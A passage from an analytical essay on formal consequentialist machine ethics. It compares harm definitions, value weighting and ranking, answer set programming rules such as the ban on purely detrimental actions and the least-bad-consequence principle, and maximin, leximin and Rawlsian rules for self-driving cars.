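For strict harm, they add a third condition, that the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse. They use a version of Halpern and Pearl's definition of causation.

They apply this to an autonomous car that finds a stationary vehicle in its path. A crash is eight seconds away, and the driver, Bob, would have ten seconds to respond to an alert. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him. Suppose being unhurt is worth 1, the injury 0.5, and a collision with the vehicle 0. If the default is 1, Bob's outcome is below it. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, we can hold fixed the fact that the car never hit the stationary vehicle, and Bob would then have been unhurt if the car had not steered into the fence. Steering into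 the fence therefore harmed him. It did not strictly harm him, because the car would otherwise have hit the vehicle and left him at 0.

Bob claims that he could have swerved around the vehicle if the car had alerted him. If this option is added to the model and Bob is right, the harm becomes strict. Beckers and colleagues want the model to show exactly where Bob and the manufacturer disagree, not to settle who is right. Under the basic definition of Richens and colleagues, the result also depends on how alerting Bob is treated. Steering into the fence causes no harm and a benefit of 0.5 if the default is to do nothing, but a harm of 0.5 if the default is to alert Bob.

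A default level of well-being can also separate harming someone from failing to benefit them. Beckers and colleagues compare a man who decides not to give his friend a set of golf clubs with a diner who decides not to tip a waiter, two cases with the same causal structure. The friend had no reason to expect the clubs, so he is not below his default. A waiter who gets no tip is below his default in the United States, where he can expect one, but not in a country without tipping. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for setting the default, and they treat disagreement about euthanasia, for example, as disagreement about what the default should be.

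Each group has criticised the other's definition. Beckers and colleagues point out that if harm is measured against a default action, an agent who takes that action can never cause harm. Suppose the default is to follow clinical guidelines, and a doctor who follows them prescribes a drug that causes a rare allergic reaction far worse than the illness. The doctor has clearly harmed the patient, but the definition gives a harm of zero. Making no treatment the default would fix this case, but then a doctor who negligently withheld a necessary drug would be counted as causing no harm. Richens and colleagues recommend different defaults for different questions, such as a placebo for measuring the harm of a medicine and standard clinical policy for judging negligence.

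In turn, Richens and colleagues say that the rival definition counts some harmless actions as harmful and is too slow to compute except in simple models. It could not handle their drug example, where the dose can take any value in a range. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable, but expect the models people use for harm to be small enough to check every possibility.

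### The assumptions behind the numbers

Even with a baseline, adding weights requires a common scale for different people and different kinds of benefit. The doctor, for example, counts curing one patient as exactly as good as curing another, however ill each was. Berreby and colleagues say that assigning weights is not trivial, and suggest deriving them from preferences, so that a preferred value gets a greater weight.

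But a preference does not determine how much greater the weight should be. Suppose a programmer prefers helpfulness to politeness and must choose between being helpful to one person and being polite to ten. Weights of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for politeness fit this preference, but so do weights of 20 and 1. With the first pair, being polite to ten people outweighs being helpful to one by 10 to 2. With the second, being helpful to one outweighs being polite to ten by 20 to 10.

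The treatment case has the same weakness, because it counts one death as cancelling one cure. Most of its cures end an illness that the patient could have lived with, so a death should probably count for more. Suppose a death counts as much as k cures. At k = 1, the principle of benefits versus costs forbids only Alpha. It also forbids Beta once k exceeds 1.2, and Gamma once k exceeds about 1.67. Act utilitarianism chooses Gamma until k reaches 3.5, and Alpha above that. If the default is no treatment and untreated patients stay ill, the extra penalty for harm that Richens and colleagues use has the same effect here, with k equal to 1 + λ, but someone still has to choose λ.

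### Ranking values instead of weighing them

An ordinal method ranks values by priority, so it needs no exchange rates between them. Gervois, Bourgne and Lesot (2023), in *Différentiation des modalités du Bien*, start with the example of a doctor who can either save one patient's life or hand out chocolates to eleven patients. Saving the life scores 10 for human life, and the chocolates score 11 for pleasure, one point for each patient. Adding up each action's scores favours the chocolates. Raising the score for the life doesn't solve the problem, because enough chocolates would still outweigh it.

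A second method, Pareto dominance, prefers an action only if it is better for at least one value and no worse for any other. It cannot decide this case, since each option is better for a different value. Gervois and colleagues add a ranking in which some values are superior to others, though it need not rank every pair. Their rule prefers action o to action o′ when:

- o scores higher than o′ on at least one value, and
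- for every value on which o scores lower, there is a superior value on which o scores higher.

If the programmer ranks human life above the pleasure of eating chocolate, the doctor should save the patient no matter how many people would like a chocolate. If the programmer ranks no values, the rule is the same as Pareto dominance.

The treatment case fits this form if curing patients and avoiding deaths are treated as separate values. Cures and deaths both increase from Alpha to Beta to Gamma, so Pareto dominance gives no preference between any of them. The order from best to worst is Alpha, Beta, Gamma if avoiding deaths is the superior value, and the reverse if curing is. The programmer has to choose between these orders openly, whereas the rights valuation produced its order through a rule about patients who stay ill.

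Gervois and colleagues prove that their rule's preferences between actions never contradict one another if the ranking of values contains no cycles and is transitive (if x is superior to y and y to z, then x is superior to z). They also use a cycle of four values to construct two actions that the rule ranks above each other. When two values conflict and neither is superior, the rule may leave the choice open. Ranking every pair of values settles every choice between actions with different scores, because the most important value on which they differ decides it. But this makes priority absolute, so the smallest gain in human life would outweigh any loss of lesser values. That is hard to accept because many ordinary choices slightly change somebody's risk of death.

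The method also removes fewer numbers than it first appears to. It avoids comparing life with pleasure, but the 11 for chocolate is a sum over eleven people, so the doctor has already compared one patient's pleasure with another's. Gervois and colleagues acknowledge that their representation hides this earlier step.

The three prescriptions require different information. Applying the rule against purely detrimental actions requires knowing only whether each consequence is good or bad. The principle of least bad consequence requires consequences ranked from worse to better, and the principle of benefits versus costs requires amounts that can be added. An ordinal method cannot supply those amounts, and ranking values does not by itself determine which consequences are bad.

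In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) use thresholds instead. For each value, an agent sets a minimum standard and rates every fact about the world. A fact is acceptable only if it meets every standard. With standards of 1 for one value and 2 for another, a fact rated 1 and 3 passes, but a fact rated 2 and 1 fails, because a surplus on one value cannot make up for a shortfall on another. The program rules out any action that would bring about an unacceptable fact. Wyner and colleagues connect this approach with satisficing consequentialism, the view that an action need only have consequences that are good enough.

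In the basic version, an action may leave an unacceptable fact in place but may not introduce one, which amounts to using the status quo as the baseline. A stricter version also requires an action to remove any unacceptable fact among its preconditions. Facts that the agent has not rated are treated as acceptable, so a missing judgement again leads to permission.

If the doctor's standard accepts up to 27 deaths among 100 patients, the program rules out Gamma and accepts Alpha and Beta, but does not rank them. Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between two acceptable actions to future work.

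## The rule against purely detrimental actions

Berreby and colleagues think the prohibition of purely detrimental actions is relevant to most ethical scenarios, but they see it as a supplement to principles that focus on actions with both good and bad effects.

### The code line by line

The ban forbids an action if the program can derive `hasBad` for it but not `hasGood`. With plainer names than the original and some labels left out, the rules for these two conditions are:

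```
hasBad(Action)  :- available(Action), cons(Action,T,Event),
                   bad(Event,N,Value).
hasGood(Action) :- available(Action), cons(Action,T,Event),
                   good(Event,N,Value).
```

Under the `hasBad` rule, an action has a bad consequence if it leads to at least one event that is bad in relation to some value or right. The `hasGood` rule works the same way for good events.

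Nothing later in the code uses `N`, the number of people involved, so one death and a thousand deaths have the same effect on the verdict. The code also covers only events that follow from the action. If a programmer marks the act of shooting as bad but does not model the victim's death as a separate event, the ban permits the shooting.

In the treatment case, the ban permits Alpha, Beta and Gamma because each cures somebody, even though Alpha kills more patients than it cures. The ban also permits all three when the doctor values the right to life instead of helpfulness, but the choice of value matters for other drugs. Under helpfulness, leaving someone ill is neutral, so the ban would forbid a drug that killed one patient and left the other 99 ill. The right to life counts leaving someone ill as good, so the ban would permit that drug and forbid only one that killed all 100.

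If the doctor also recognised a right to property, the ban would permit even that drug, because the program counts killing as good for property. Marking everything except violations as neutral would prevent this. But then no event would be good, so the ban would forbid any action that leads to a violation, including all three treatments.

Such a weak standard has the advantage of needing very little information. The doctor does not have to decide how many cures make up for a death or whether a child counts for more than an adult, or find out what other treatments exist. Any weights with the same signs lead to the same verdict, so people who disagree about the sizes of the weights can still agree about what the ban forbids.

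The ban is also an absolute rule, so whether it permits an action does not depend on the alternatives. Limarga, Song and colleagues call this property Independence in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*. It means that an option that is permissible among one set of alternatives stays permissible among any other set that contains it. They test five principles, not including the ban, and the only one with this property is a rule that compares each plan with the starting point.

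### Trivial benefits, missing benefits and forced choices

The rule permits any action that has at least one benefit, however trivial the benefit and however great the harm. Suppose treatment Delta kills 99 patients and cures one, while treatment Epsilon gives one patient a headache and has no other effect. The rule permits Delta and forbids Epsilon.

Outside medicine, most harmful actions benefit somebody, usually the person who performs them. A robber gains money, and a factory owner who dumps waste in a river saves the cost of treating it. The rule against purely detrimental actions permits both actions if the valuation counts benefits to everyone. It also permits breaking windows for fun if the vandal's enjoyment counts as good.

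The opposite mistake occurs when the model omits a benefit. Suppose a nurse vaccinates a child, and the programmer has entered the pain of the injection but not the immunity. Negation as failure then treats the vaccination as having no benefit, and the rule forbids it. The same happens if the model includes the immunity but the simulation stops before the child is exposed to the virus.

Answer set programming also has a stronger negation, which holds only when the program can derive that a statement is false. A programmer could use it to restrict the ban to actions that somebody has explicitly declared to have no benefits. The program would then permit the vaccination, but it would also permit poisoning a well until somebody declared that doing so has no benefits.

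The ban tends to be too strict when the description of an action is sparse and too permissive when it is detailed, since a detailed description usually includes someone who gains. It works best when the programmer includes the important benefits and leaves out the trivial ones, but choosing between them requires some of the weighing that the ban was supposed to make unnecessary.

A different problem is that the ban can forbid every option in a forced choice. Suppose an agent must send the trolley down one of two tracks, killing either one person or five, and the valuation assigns a value only to killing, which it counts as bad. Each option then has a bad consequence and no good one, so the ban forbids both.

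Adding the survivors to the model still doesn't let the ban on purely detrimental actions distinguish one death from five. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel's *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* describes a software library that lets a robot judge an action by several moral principles. In its trolley model, the one person's death has a weight of −1 and that person's survival a weight of 1, while the weights for the five are −5 and 5. Somebody survives whichever track the trolley takes, so the ban would now permit both options.

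### Whether the ban is consequentialist

The ban judges an action only by the value of what it brings about, so it fits the definition of consequentialism. It also fits what Limarga and colleagues call the hallmark of consequentialism, that two plans with identical consequences must receive the same verdict. A more demanding test is whether the ban follows from act utilitarianism. That depends on whether the agent has a neutral option, which is an available action, often doing nothing, whose weight is zero. If there is one, the derivation is short:

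1. A purely detrimental action has at least one bad consequence and no good ones, so its weight is negative (as long as every person and value counts for something).
2. The neutral option has a weight of zero, which is greater.
3. Act utilitarianism forbids any action when another available action has a greater weight.
4. Act utilitarianism therefore forbids the purely detrimental action.

For an act utilitarian, the ban is a shortcut. If the program has the information that the agent could have done nothing and that doing nothing was neutral, it can reject a purely detrimental action without calculating any totals.

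The derivation fails without a neutral option. In the forced choice between one death and five, the ban forbids the option with one death, which act utilitarianism permits. The doctor would face the same conflict if the three treatments killed 20, 25 and 30 patients and cured nobody, because the ban would forbid all three, including Alpha, which act utilitarianism would permit. The ban forbids something that act utilitarianism permits only when a purely detrimental action is the best one available, which requires every option to have a negative weight.

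Whether doing nothing is neutral depends on the baseline. Compared with the status quo, standing by while the trolley kills five people has a weight of −5. If inaction is the baseline, standing by has a weight of zero by definition, and pulling the lever has a benefit because it saves five people who would otherwise die.

In forced choices, the ban breaks a requirement that Limarga and colleagues call Consistency Preservation, which is that if any options are available, at least one must be permissible. They prove that utilitarianism meets this requirement and report that three harm-based rules do not. They don't think this counts heavily against those rules, because an ethical dilemma may be a situation in which every option violates a principle. A philosopher who believes in such dilemmas could defend the ban in the same way. That defense is a poor one for a consequentialist, who thinks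 one death is better than five and wants the verdict to reflect this. An agent that has to act also needs some further rule to tell it which forbidden option to take.

One possible repair is to excuse unavoidable harms. In the No New Harm principle that Limarga and colleagues code, a plan may not introduce a harm unless that harm occurs under every available plan. Whether this helps depends on how the programmer describes the harms. If the harms are "the one person is dead" and "the five people are dead", the agent can avoid either of them, so the principle still forbids both options. Suppose the programmer instead enters "at least one person is dead", "at least two people are dead" and so on up to five. At least one person dies under every plan, so that harm does not rule out either option. The agent can avoid the other harms, so the principle forbids the option with five deaths and permits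 the option with one.

### Nonmaleficence and do-no-harm

In medical ethics, the principle most similar to the ban is nonmaleficence, the duty not to harm patients. It is one of the principles in Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and is often stated as "first, do no harm". Richens and colleagues take this maxim to mean that a doctor's responsibility not to harm patients overrides the responsibility to benefit them. On this reading, nonmaleficence is much stricter than the ban. Gamma violates nonmaleficence by killing 30 patients, however many others it cures, but a single cure is enough to satisfy the ban.

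*Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) questions whether the harm that the duty of nonmaleficence forbids is the counterfactual harm that Richens and colleagues define. Modern medical ethics may instead treat nonmaleficence as a duty to meet a due standard of care. The paper therefore proposes a second definition of harm, which starts from the features of a patient that a doctor must consider to meet that standard.

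The two approaches give different results when careful treatment goes wrong. Suppose a doctor takes every relevant feature into account and prescribes a drug that does the patient no good and causes an unforeseeable reaction. The doctor has met the standard of care, but a program that used the ban to appraise the prescription would still classify it as impermissible, because the ban depends only on the consequences.

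Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, code a strict do-no-harm principle, which forbids any action that causes harm. For a single action, the program checks whether each bad fact that holds at the end would still hold if the agent had done nothing. If any would not, the action is impermissible. Plans with several actions need a more complicated check. Because benefits don't count, this principle forbids all three treatments, all of which the ban on purely detrimental actions permits.

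Doing nothing always passes this test. In the trolley problem, the principle therefore forbids pulling the lever and permits standing by, although four more people die. Lindner and colleagues nevertheless call do-no-harm consequentialist. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) does too, though it lists only two of the 60 papers it reviews under this principle. The label is doubtful. Lindner and colleagues say that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it matters to the principle, but an impartial ranking of outcomes would put five deaths below one regardless of who caused them.

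They also code a stricter version, based on Isaac Asimov's fictional first law of robotics, which forbids allowing avoidable harm as well as causing it. This removes the privilege of inaction, but it leaves the agent with no permissible option in the trolley problem. Limarga and colleagues get the same result for a robot in a burning building when injuries to the employees and damage to the building both count as harms. If the robot evacuates people first, the fire does more damage to the building, and if it puts out the fire first, people get hurt.

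Programmers can also disagree about when an action causes a harm. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses a simpler test, under which a plan causes a bad fact if the fact holds at the end and one of the plan's actions had it as an effect. The 2019 and 2022 tests give the same result for the trolley, but they can differ when the harm would have happened anyway. In the HERA paper's boat dilemma, an overloaded boat carrying four people is about to sink, and throwing the heaviest person into the sea would save the other three. That person dies either way, so the 2019 test permits the throw. The 2022 test forbids the throw if the programmer enters the death as one of its effects.

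### The Pareto principle

The HERA software includes another rule that needs only signs. Under its Pareto principle, an option is permissible unless some other option dominates it. Option A dominates option B when:

- every good consequence of B is also a consequence of A,
- every bad consequence of A is also a consequence of B, and
- A has a good consequence that B lacks, or B has a bad consequence that A lacks.

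Sarmiento and colleagues summarise the principle more loosely, as forbidding an action if another has better positive consequences or less bad negative ones. That "or" would make the principle forbid all three treatments, because Gamma leads to more cures than Alpha or Beta, and Alpha leads to fewer deaths than Beta or Gamma. The HERA definition permits all three, since no treatment leads to at least as many cures as another without more deaths.

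If doing nothing has no good or bad consequences, it dominates every purely detrimental action, so the Pareto principle forbids everything that the ban forbids. It also forbids some needless harm that the ban permits. For example, the ban permits operating without an anaesthetic if the operation cures the patient, but the Pareto principle forbids it when the surgeon could perform the same operation with an anaesthetic and no other consequence would be worse. The principle never forbids every option, because a finite list always contains at least one option that no other dominates. To apply the principle, however, the program needs a list of alternatives.

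Comparing consequences without weighing them has its own drawback, which appears in Stuart Armstrong's "cake or death" problem. A robot can kill three people or bake them a cake, but does not know which is good. In one possibility that Lindner and colleagues model, both are bad, with weights of −3 for the killing and −1 for the cake. The table shows which options each rule permits in this case and the earlier ones, with the trolley survivors included in the model. The Pareto and utilitarian entries for the trolley, the boat and the cake come from Lindner and colleagues, and the other entries follow from the definitions.

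| Case | Ban | Do-no-harm (2019) | Pareto principle | Act utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | Both | Standing by | Both | Pulling the lever |
| Boat | Throwing | Both | Throwing | Throwing |
| Cake or death, both bad | Neither | Neither | Both | Cake |
| Treatment case | All three | None | All three | Gamma |

The Pareto principle permits killing three people here because the alternative has a different bad consequence, a cake, and the principle cannot take into account that the cake is less bad. The ban on purely detrimental actions forbids the killing, but it also forbids the cake.

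## The rule of the least bad consequence

Unlike the ban on purely detrimental actions and the Pareto principle, the principle of least bad consequence takes into account how bad each consequence is. It forbids an action if another action's worst consequence is less bad. In the cake case, it permits only the cake, because the cake's worst consequence has a weight of −1, compared with −3 for the killing. In the forced choice between two trolley tracks, it permits only the track on which one person dies instead of five. Because the principle selects the best available option, the agent always has a permissible one.

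### Finding the worst consequence

With plainer names than the original, and without some labels and one redundant condition, Berreby and colleagues code the rule as follows:

```
worse(E1,E2)   :- weight(E1,N1), weight(E2,N2), N1<N2.
notWorst(A,E1) :- cons(A,T,E1), cons(A,T,E2), worse(E2,E1).
worst(A,E)     :- cons(A,T,E), event(E), not notWorst(A,E).
impermissible(A1) :- worst(A1,E1), worst(A2,E2),
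                     worse(E1,E2), A1!=A2.
```

One event is worse than another if it has a lower weight. An event is not an action's worst consequence if the same action also leads to a worse event. Any consequence the program cannot exclude this way is the worst. The last rule compares the worst consequences of two different actions (`!=` means "is not equal to").

Alpha's worst consequence is the killing of 20 patients, with a weight of −20. The worst consequences of Beta and Gamma have weights of −25 and −30. The rule therefore permits only Alpha, although Alpha kills more patients than it cures. The verdict is the same whether the doctor values helpfulness or the right to life, since the killings have the same weights under both.

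The doctor can also use the rule without deciding how many cures one death outweighs. If each death counted for ten cures, the weights would be −200, −250 and −300, and Alpha would still have the least bad consequence. But this is only because cures have no influence on the verdict. If a fourth treatment killed 21 patients and cured the other 79, the rule would forbid it and still permit Alpha, which cures 15.

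### Two readings of "any"

Berreby and colleagues write that an action is impermissible if its worst consequence is worse than that of "any other available action". "Any" could mean at least one other action or every other action. Their code uses the first meaning, which makes Beta impermissible because Alpha's worst consequence is less bad.

Sarmiento and colleagues paraphrase the principle in the other sense, so that an action is impermissible if its worst consequence is the least good of all the alternatives. This version permits Alpha and Beta and forbids only Gamma. The two versions agree whenever there are just two options with different worst consequences, so the usual trolley problem does not distinguish them.

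The code's version is easier to defend because adding a worse option never makes a forbidden action permissible. Under the paraphrase, an agent could excuse almost any action by finding a worse alternative. For example, if the doctor heard of a treatment that kills all 100 patients, that treatment would become the forbidden one and Gamma would become permissible.

### An earlier version about lying

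The rule comes from an earlier program in which the programmer ranked consequences by hand. In *Ethical System Formalization using Non-Monotonic Logics*, Ganascia (2007) offered it as a model of Aristotle's ethics, which he summarised as choosing the least unjust of the available actions. An action is just if its worst consequence is no worse than the worst consequence of any other action.

Ganascia tested the rule on a case that Immanuel Kant and Benjamin Constant had argued about. A murderer asks where your friend is hiding, and telling the truth will lead to the friend's death. At first the program included only the statements that lying and murder were both bad. With no preference between them, it treated each as worse than the other, so half of the answer sets recommended telling the truth and half recommended lying. When Ganascia added the statement that a lie is better than a murder,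 every answer set that recommended telling the truth disappeared. He pointed out that no general principle supplied this preference, and that somebody had to enter it without justification.

Numerical weights remove the ambiguity, because two numbers cannot each be lower than the other. But if a programmer went back to ranking by hand and again entered lying and murder as each worse than the other, the 2017 rule would forbid both answers to the murderer.

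### Maximin and the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi

Berreby and colleagues also call their principle *maximum minimorum*, and say that it is particularly relevant to decisions under uncertainty. An agent who assumes bad luck expects each action to turn out as badly as it can, and so picks the action whose worst result is best. This is maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa examined in their textbook *Games and Decisions* (1957). If U(a, s) is the value of doing a when the world is in state s, maximin chooses the action a with the greatest value of:

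min over s of U(a, s)

The agent does not know which state is actual. John Rawls made the rule famous among philosophers with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing their own talents or social position. He argued that they would follow maximin and judge each society by how its worst-off members fare. Rawls called the resulting standard for inequalities the difference principle.

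The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin was irrational. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he asks the reader to imagine living in New York and receiving two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but taking it requires a flight.

| | The plane crashes | The plane lands safely |
|---|---|---|
| New York job | Alive, poor job | Alive, poor job |
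| Chicago job | Dead | Alive, excellent job |

The worst result of choosing Chicago is death, so maximin selects New York, however safe the flight and however much better the Chicago job. Someone who followed maximin consistently could never cross a street. Harsanyi argued that the rule violates a continuity requirement. A crash should matter less as its probability falls towards zero, but under maximin it matters just as much until the probability is exactly zero. He preferred to maximise expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability.

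Rawls did not recommend maximin for every decision. He gave three features of a situation that make it reasonable:

- The chooser has good reason to discount estimates of probability.
- The chooser cares little about gaining more than the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could hardly accept.

Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to sensible decisions only when it yields about the same expected utility as his own rule. He thought that when the two differ greatly, maximin is always the wrong one.

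Harsanyi also objected to the difference principle itself. In his example, two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. Patient A is otherwise healthy, while patient B has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle gives the drug to B, who is worse off, although A would benefit far more. Rawls accepted such implications because he thought that sacrificing the worse-off person for a greater total would treat that person merely as a means. Harsanyi thought this was a forced reading of Kant. Refusing B a drug to which B had no prior claim does not use B's body or abilities for anyone's benefit. And if it did count as treating B as a means, withholding the drug from A to give B a smaller benefit would be worse.

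Moehler (2018) argues in *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* that people misdescribe the dispute as a technical disagreement about decision theory. On his account, Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi models an impersonal point of view by giving everyone an equal chance of being anybody. If he is right, the flight to Chicago example cannot settle what a just society looks like, although it remains a serious objection to using maximin for everyday choices.

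The treatment case is closer to an everyday choice than to the founding of a society, and it has none of Rawls's three features. The doctor knows exactly how many patients each treatment will cure and kill. The cures above the guaranteed minimum matter a great deal, and the minimum itself includes 20 deaths. In *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974), Rawls wrote that he did not mean the criterion to apply to small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

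### From possible outcomes to single effects

The coded rule is not quite maximin, because it takes the minimum over something else. If C(a) is the set of events that follow from action a, and w(e) is the weight of event e, the code chooses the action with the greatest value of:

min over e in C(a) of w(e)

Maximin compares whole outcomes, only one of which will happen, while the code compares single events within one outcome, all of which will happen. Each treatment in the doctor's simulation has only one possible outcome, so that outcome is also its worst. Maximin applied to the helpfulness totals of −5, 5 and 20 therefore selects Gamma, as act utilitarianism does, but the code selects Alpha.

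The usual reason for maximin does not apply to the coded rule. A cautious traveller has some reason to plan for a crash and disregard the excellent job, because a crash would prevent them from ever having it. But Gamma's 30 deaths don't prevent its 50 cures, and 30 of those cures depend on the deaths, so the possibility of bad luck doesn't justify leaving the cures out.

From a patient's point of view, the outcome is uncertain again, because a patient does not know who will die. But the worst possible result of each treatment is then death, so maximin permits all three.

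The coded rule also differs from the difference principle, which compares how well off people end up. In Harsanyi's antibiotic case, either A or B can receive the drug, and the other dies. If each death has a weight of −1, the coded rule permits either choice. If the weight reflects the years of life lost, A's death is worse and the rule gives the drug to A, as Harsanyi would. Perhaps because of such differences, Woodgate and Ajmeri list the 2017 program in their review under consequentialism and utilitarianism but not among the works that apply maximin.

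### Dividing the same harm into different events

A rule that evaluates one event at a time depends on how consequences are divided into events. The 2017 program represents the deaths from Alpha as a single event, the killing of 20 patients. A programmer could just as well enter 20 separate events, one for each patient. Each would have a weight of −1, as would each death from Beta and Gamma. The worst consequence of every treatment would then have a weight of −1, and the rule would permit all three.

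The patients' fates and the total weights are the same in both models. The choice of events affects only the minimum weight. In a forced choice between one death and five, the rule likewise permits either option if each death is a separate event.

This also makes the rule favor harm that is spread out. Suppose one factory design leads to one accident that kills two people, and another leads to a thousand accidents that kill one person each. The worst events have weights of −2 and −1, so the rule forbids the design that kills two people and permits the one that kills a thousand. A programmer could avoid this by always combining an action's harms into one event, or by always dividing them by person, but both conventions have problems. If the harms are divided, the rule treats any number of deaths as equal to one, and if they are combined, it compares total harm, so a thousand headaches in one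 event may count for more than a death.

The printed code also allows an action's "worst" consequence to be good. Suppose one treatment cures 50 patients, another cures 40, and neither has any other effect. The rule permits only the treatment that cures 50. Now suppose that this treatment also cures five more patients the next day, which the program records as a separate event. These extra cures lower the weight of its worst consequence from 50 to 5, below the other treatment's 40, so the rule now forbids it.

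### The option of treating nobody

If the doctor could also treat nobody, the verdict on Alpha would depend on how the programmer describes that option.

One way is to give treating nobody a consequence, an event in which 100 patients stay ill. This event has a weight of zero under the helpfulness valuation. It is the only consequence, so it is also the worst one, and zero is better than −20. The rule then forbids Alpha, Beta and Gamma and permits only treating nobody.

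Alternatively, the programmer may enter treating nobody as an available action that leads to no events. The program then finds no worst consequence for it. The last line of the rule requires a worst consequence for both actions, so the rule can't compare treating nobody with any other action. Treating nobody is permissible by default, but it doesn't affect the verdicts on the treatments, so Alpha stays permissible too. If nobody is treated, all 100 patients stay ill in both models, but this counts against Alpha in only one of them.

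A simple repair is to cap the value of every action's worst consequence at zero. An action with no bad consequences then scores zero, whether it has good consequences or none. Treating nobody would then count in both models, and the additional cures would no longer make a treatment impermissible.

Even with this repair, the rule forbids every action with even one bad consequence whenever a neutral option is available, because the neutral option's score of zero beats any negative score. For example, it forbids vaccinating a child if the program records the pain of the injection, however many diseases the vaccine prevents. In such cases, the rule is as strict as the do-no-harm principle. It is therefore more useful when every option does some harm than in ordinary life, where people can often choose to do nothing.

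### Leximin and minimax regret

Leximin is one of two refinements of maximin that address some of its weaknesses. It breaks ties between options with equally bad worst results by comparing their second-worst results, then their third-worst, and so on. Harsanyi notes that Rawls preferred this version of the difference principle when a more specific one was needed.

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed, takes account of missed opportunities. An option's regret in a given state is the difference between its result and the best result available in that state. The agent chooses the option with the smallest maximum regret.

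Suppose a doctor can give a group of patients one of three other drugs, Zeta, Eta and Theta. The patients all have one of two variants of a disease, but the doctor does not know which. The results are cures minus deaths:

| Drug | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Worst result | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeta | 0 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Eta | 5 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Theta | −1 | 20 | −1 | 6 |

Maximin permits Zeta and Eta. Leximin permits only Eta, because its second-worst result is 5 and Zeta's is 2. Minimax regret selects Theta, which has a small loss with variant 1 but a large gain with variant 2.

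The minimax regret ranking of two options can change when a third becomes unavailable. With Theta available, Zeta ranks above Eta because its greatest regret is 18 and Eta's is 20. If Theta runs out, the best result with variant 2 is only 2, so Zeta's greatest regret falls to 5 and Eta's to 2, and Eta ranks above Zeta. Under maximin and leximin, the ranking of two options never depends on a third.

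Leximin would partly repair the coded rule. If the program records every death as a separate event, the 20 worst consequences of each treatment all have a weight of −1. The next-worst is 0 for Alpha but still −1 for Beta and Gamma, so leximin permits only Alpha, the same result as with combined events. Leximin would not repair the factory example unless the programmer also divided the accident with two deaths, because it would otherwise compare −2 with −1 and stop there. In the treatment case, minimax regret would have the doctor give Gamma instead, because every treatment has one certain outcome and the regrets are 25 for Alpha, 15 for Beta and 0 for Gamma.

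Leximin is attractive partly because it needs little information. The agent has to rank results from worse to better but need not know how far apart they are. Minimax regret requires more than a ranking because it subtracts one result from another. Gray, in *Harsanyi and Rawls*, lists leximin's modest need for information among Rawls's reasons for it. The others he gives are that an important decision calls for caution and that a rational person may not want as much wealth or power as possible.

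### Maximin in self-driving cars

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed in 2017 that self-driving cars use a Rawlsian rule in unavoidable collisions. *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017), a blog post that summarises his article, works through a case in which a car can either slow down and hit four pedestrians or swerve into a wall and endanger its passenger. If the car slows down, each pedestrian has a 0.05 chance of survival and the passenger has a 0.99 chance. If it swerves, the passenger's chance is 0.01 and each pedestrian's is 0.99.

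The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival that any person has under each action, which is 0.05 for slowing down and 0.01 for swerving. It picks the action with the higher figure, so the car slows down and hits the pedestrians. If the lowest figures are equal, the algorithm compares the next-lowest, as leximin does, and it chooses at random if all the figures are equal. Unlike the 2017 program, it takes the minimum over people rather than events, so the result does not depend on how the programmer divides the collision into events.

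The rule makes the car slow down, which saves far fewer people on average. Of the five people, 1.19 would be expected to survive if the car slows down (4 × 0.05 + 0.99), compared with 3.97 if it swerves (4 × 0.99 + 0.01). Someone behind Harsanyi's veil of ignorance, with an equal chance of being any of the five, would want the car to swerve, because their chance of surviving would be about 79% instead of 24%. A small change in the passenger's chance of survival would also reverse the decision. If it were 0.05 instead of 0.01 after swerving, the lowest chances under the two actions would tie, the next-lowest would be higher for swerving, and the car would spare the pedestrians.

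Leben considers the objection that this result is counterintuitive. He replies that it may seem less so to people who do not know which person they will be, and that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if followed consistently. Another worry is that the algorithm might discourage people from taking precautions, because it protects whoever is most likely to die. The blog post responds that such dilemmas are rare, so a precaution will usually do more good than harm to the person who takes it.

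In *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Keeling rejects Leben's proposal. Rawls's choosers divide up primary goods, which are things that people want whatever else they want. Keeling grants that survival is such a good but doubts that a probability of survival is one, so Leben's choosers are choosing between gambles. His argument also uses the Archimedean property, a standard condition on rational preferences. Roughly, it requires that even a terrible outcome be worth risking for a gain if the terrible outcome is unlikely enough. This property is close to the continuity that Harsanyi found missing from maximin.

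Keeling also observes that with complete information, leximin saves the greater number when the choice is between one life and several. If it were certain that hitting the pedestrians would kill all four and that hitting the wall would kill the passenger, the worst-off person would die either way. The second-worst-off person would live only if the car swerved, so leximin would have it swerve. In Leben's case, then, leximin fails to protect the four pedestrians because of a difference of 0.04 between two very low chances of survival.

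Leben has continued to defend maximin for machines. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben argues that moral theories are attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and that engineers should work on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology.

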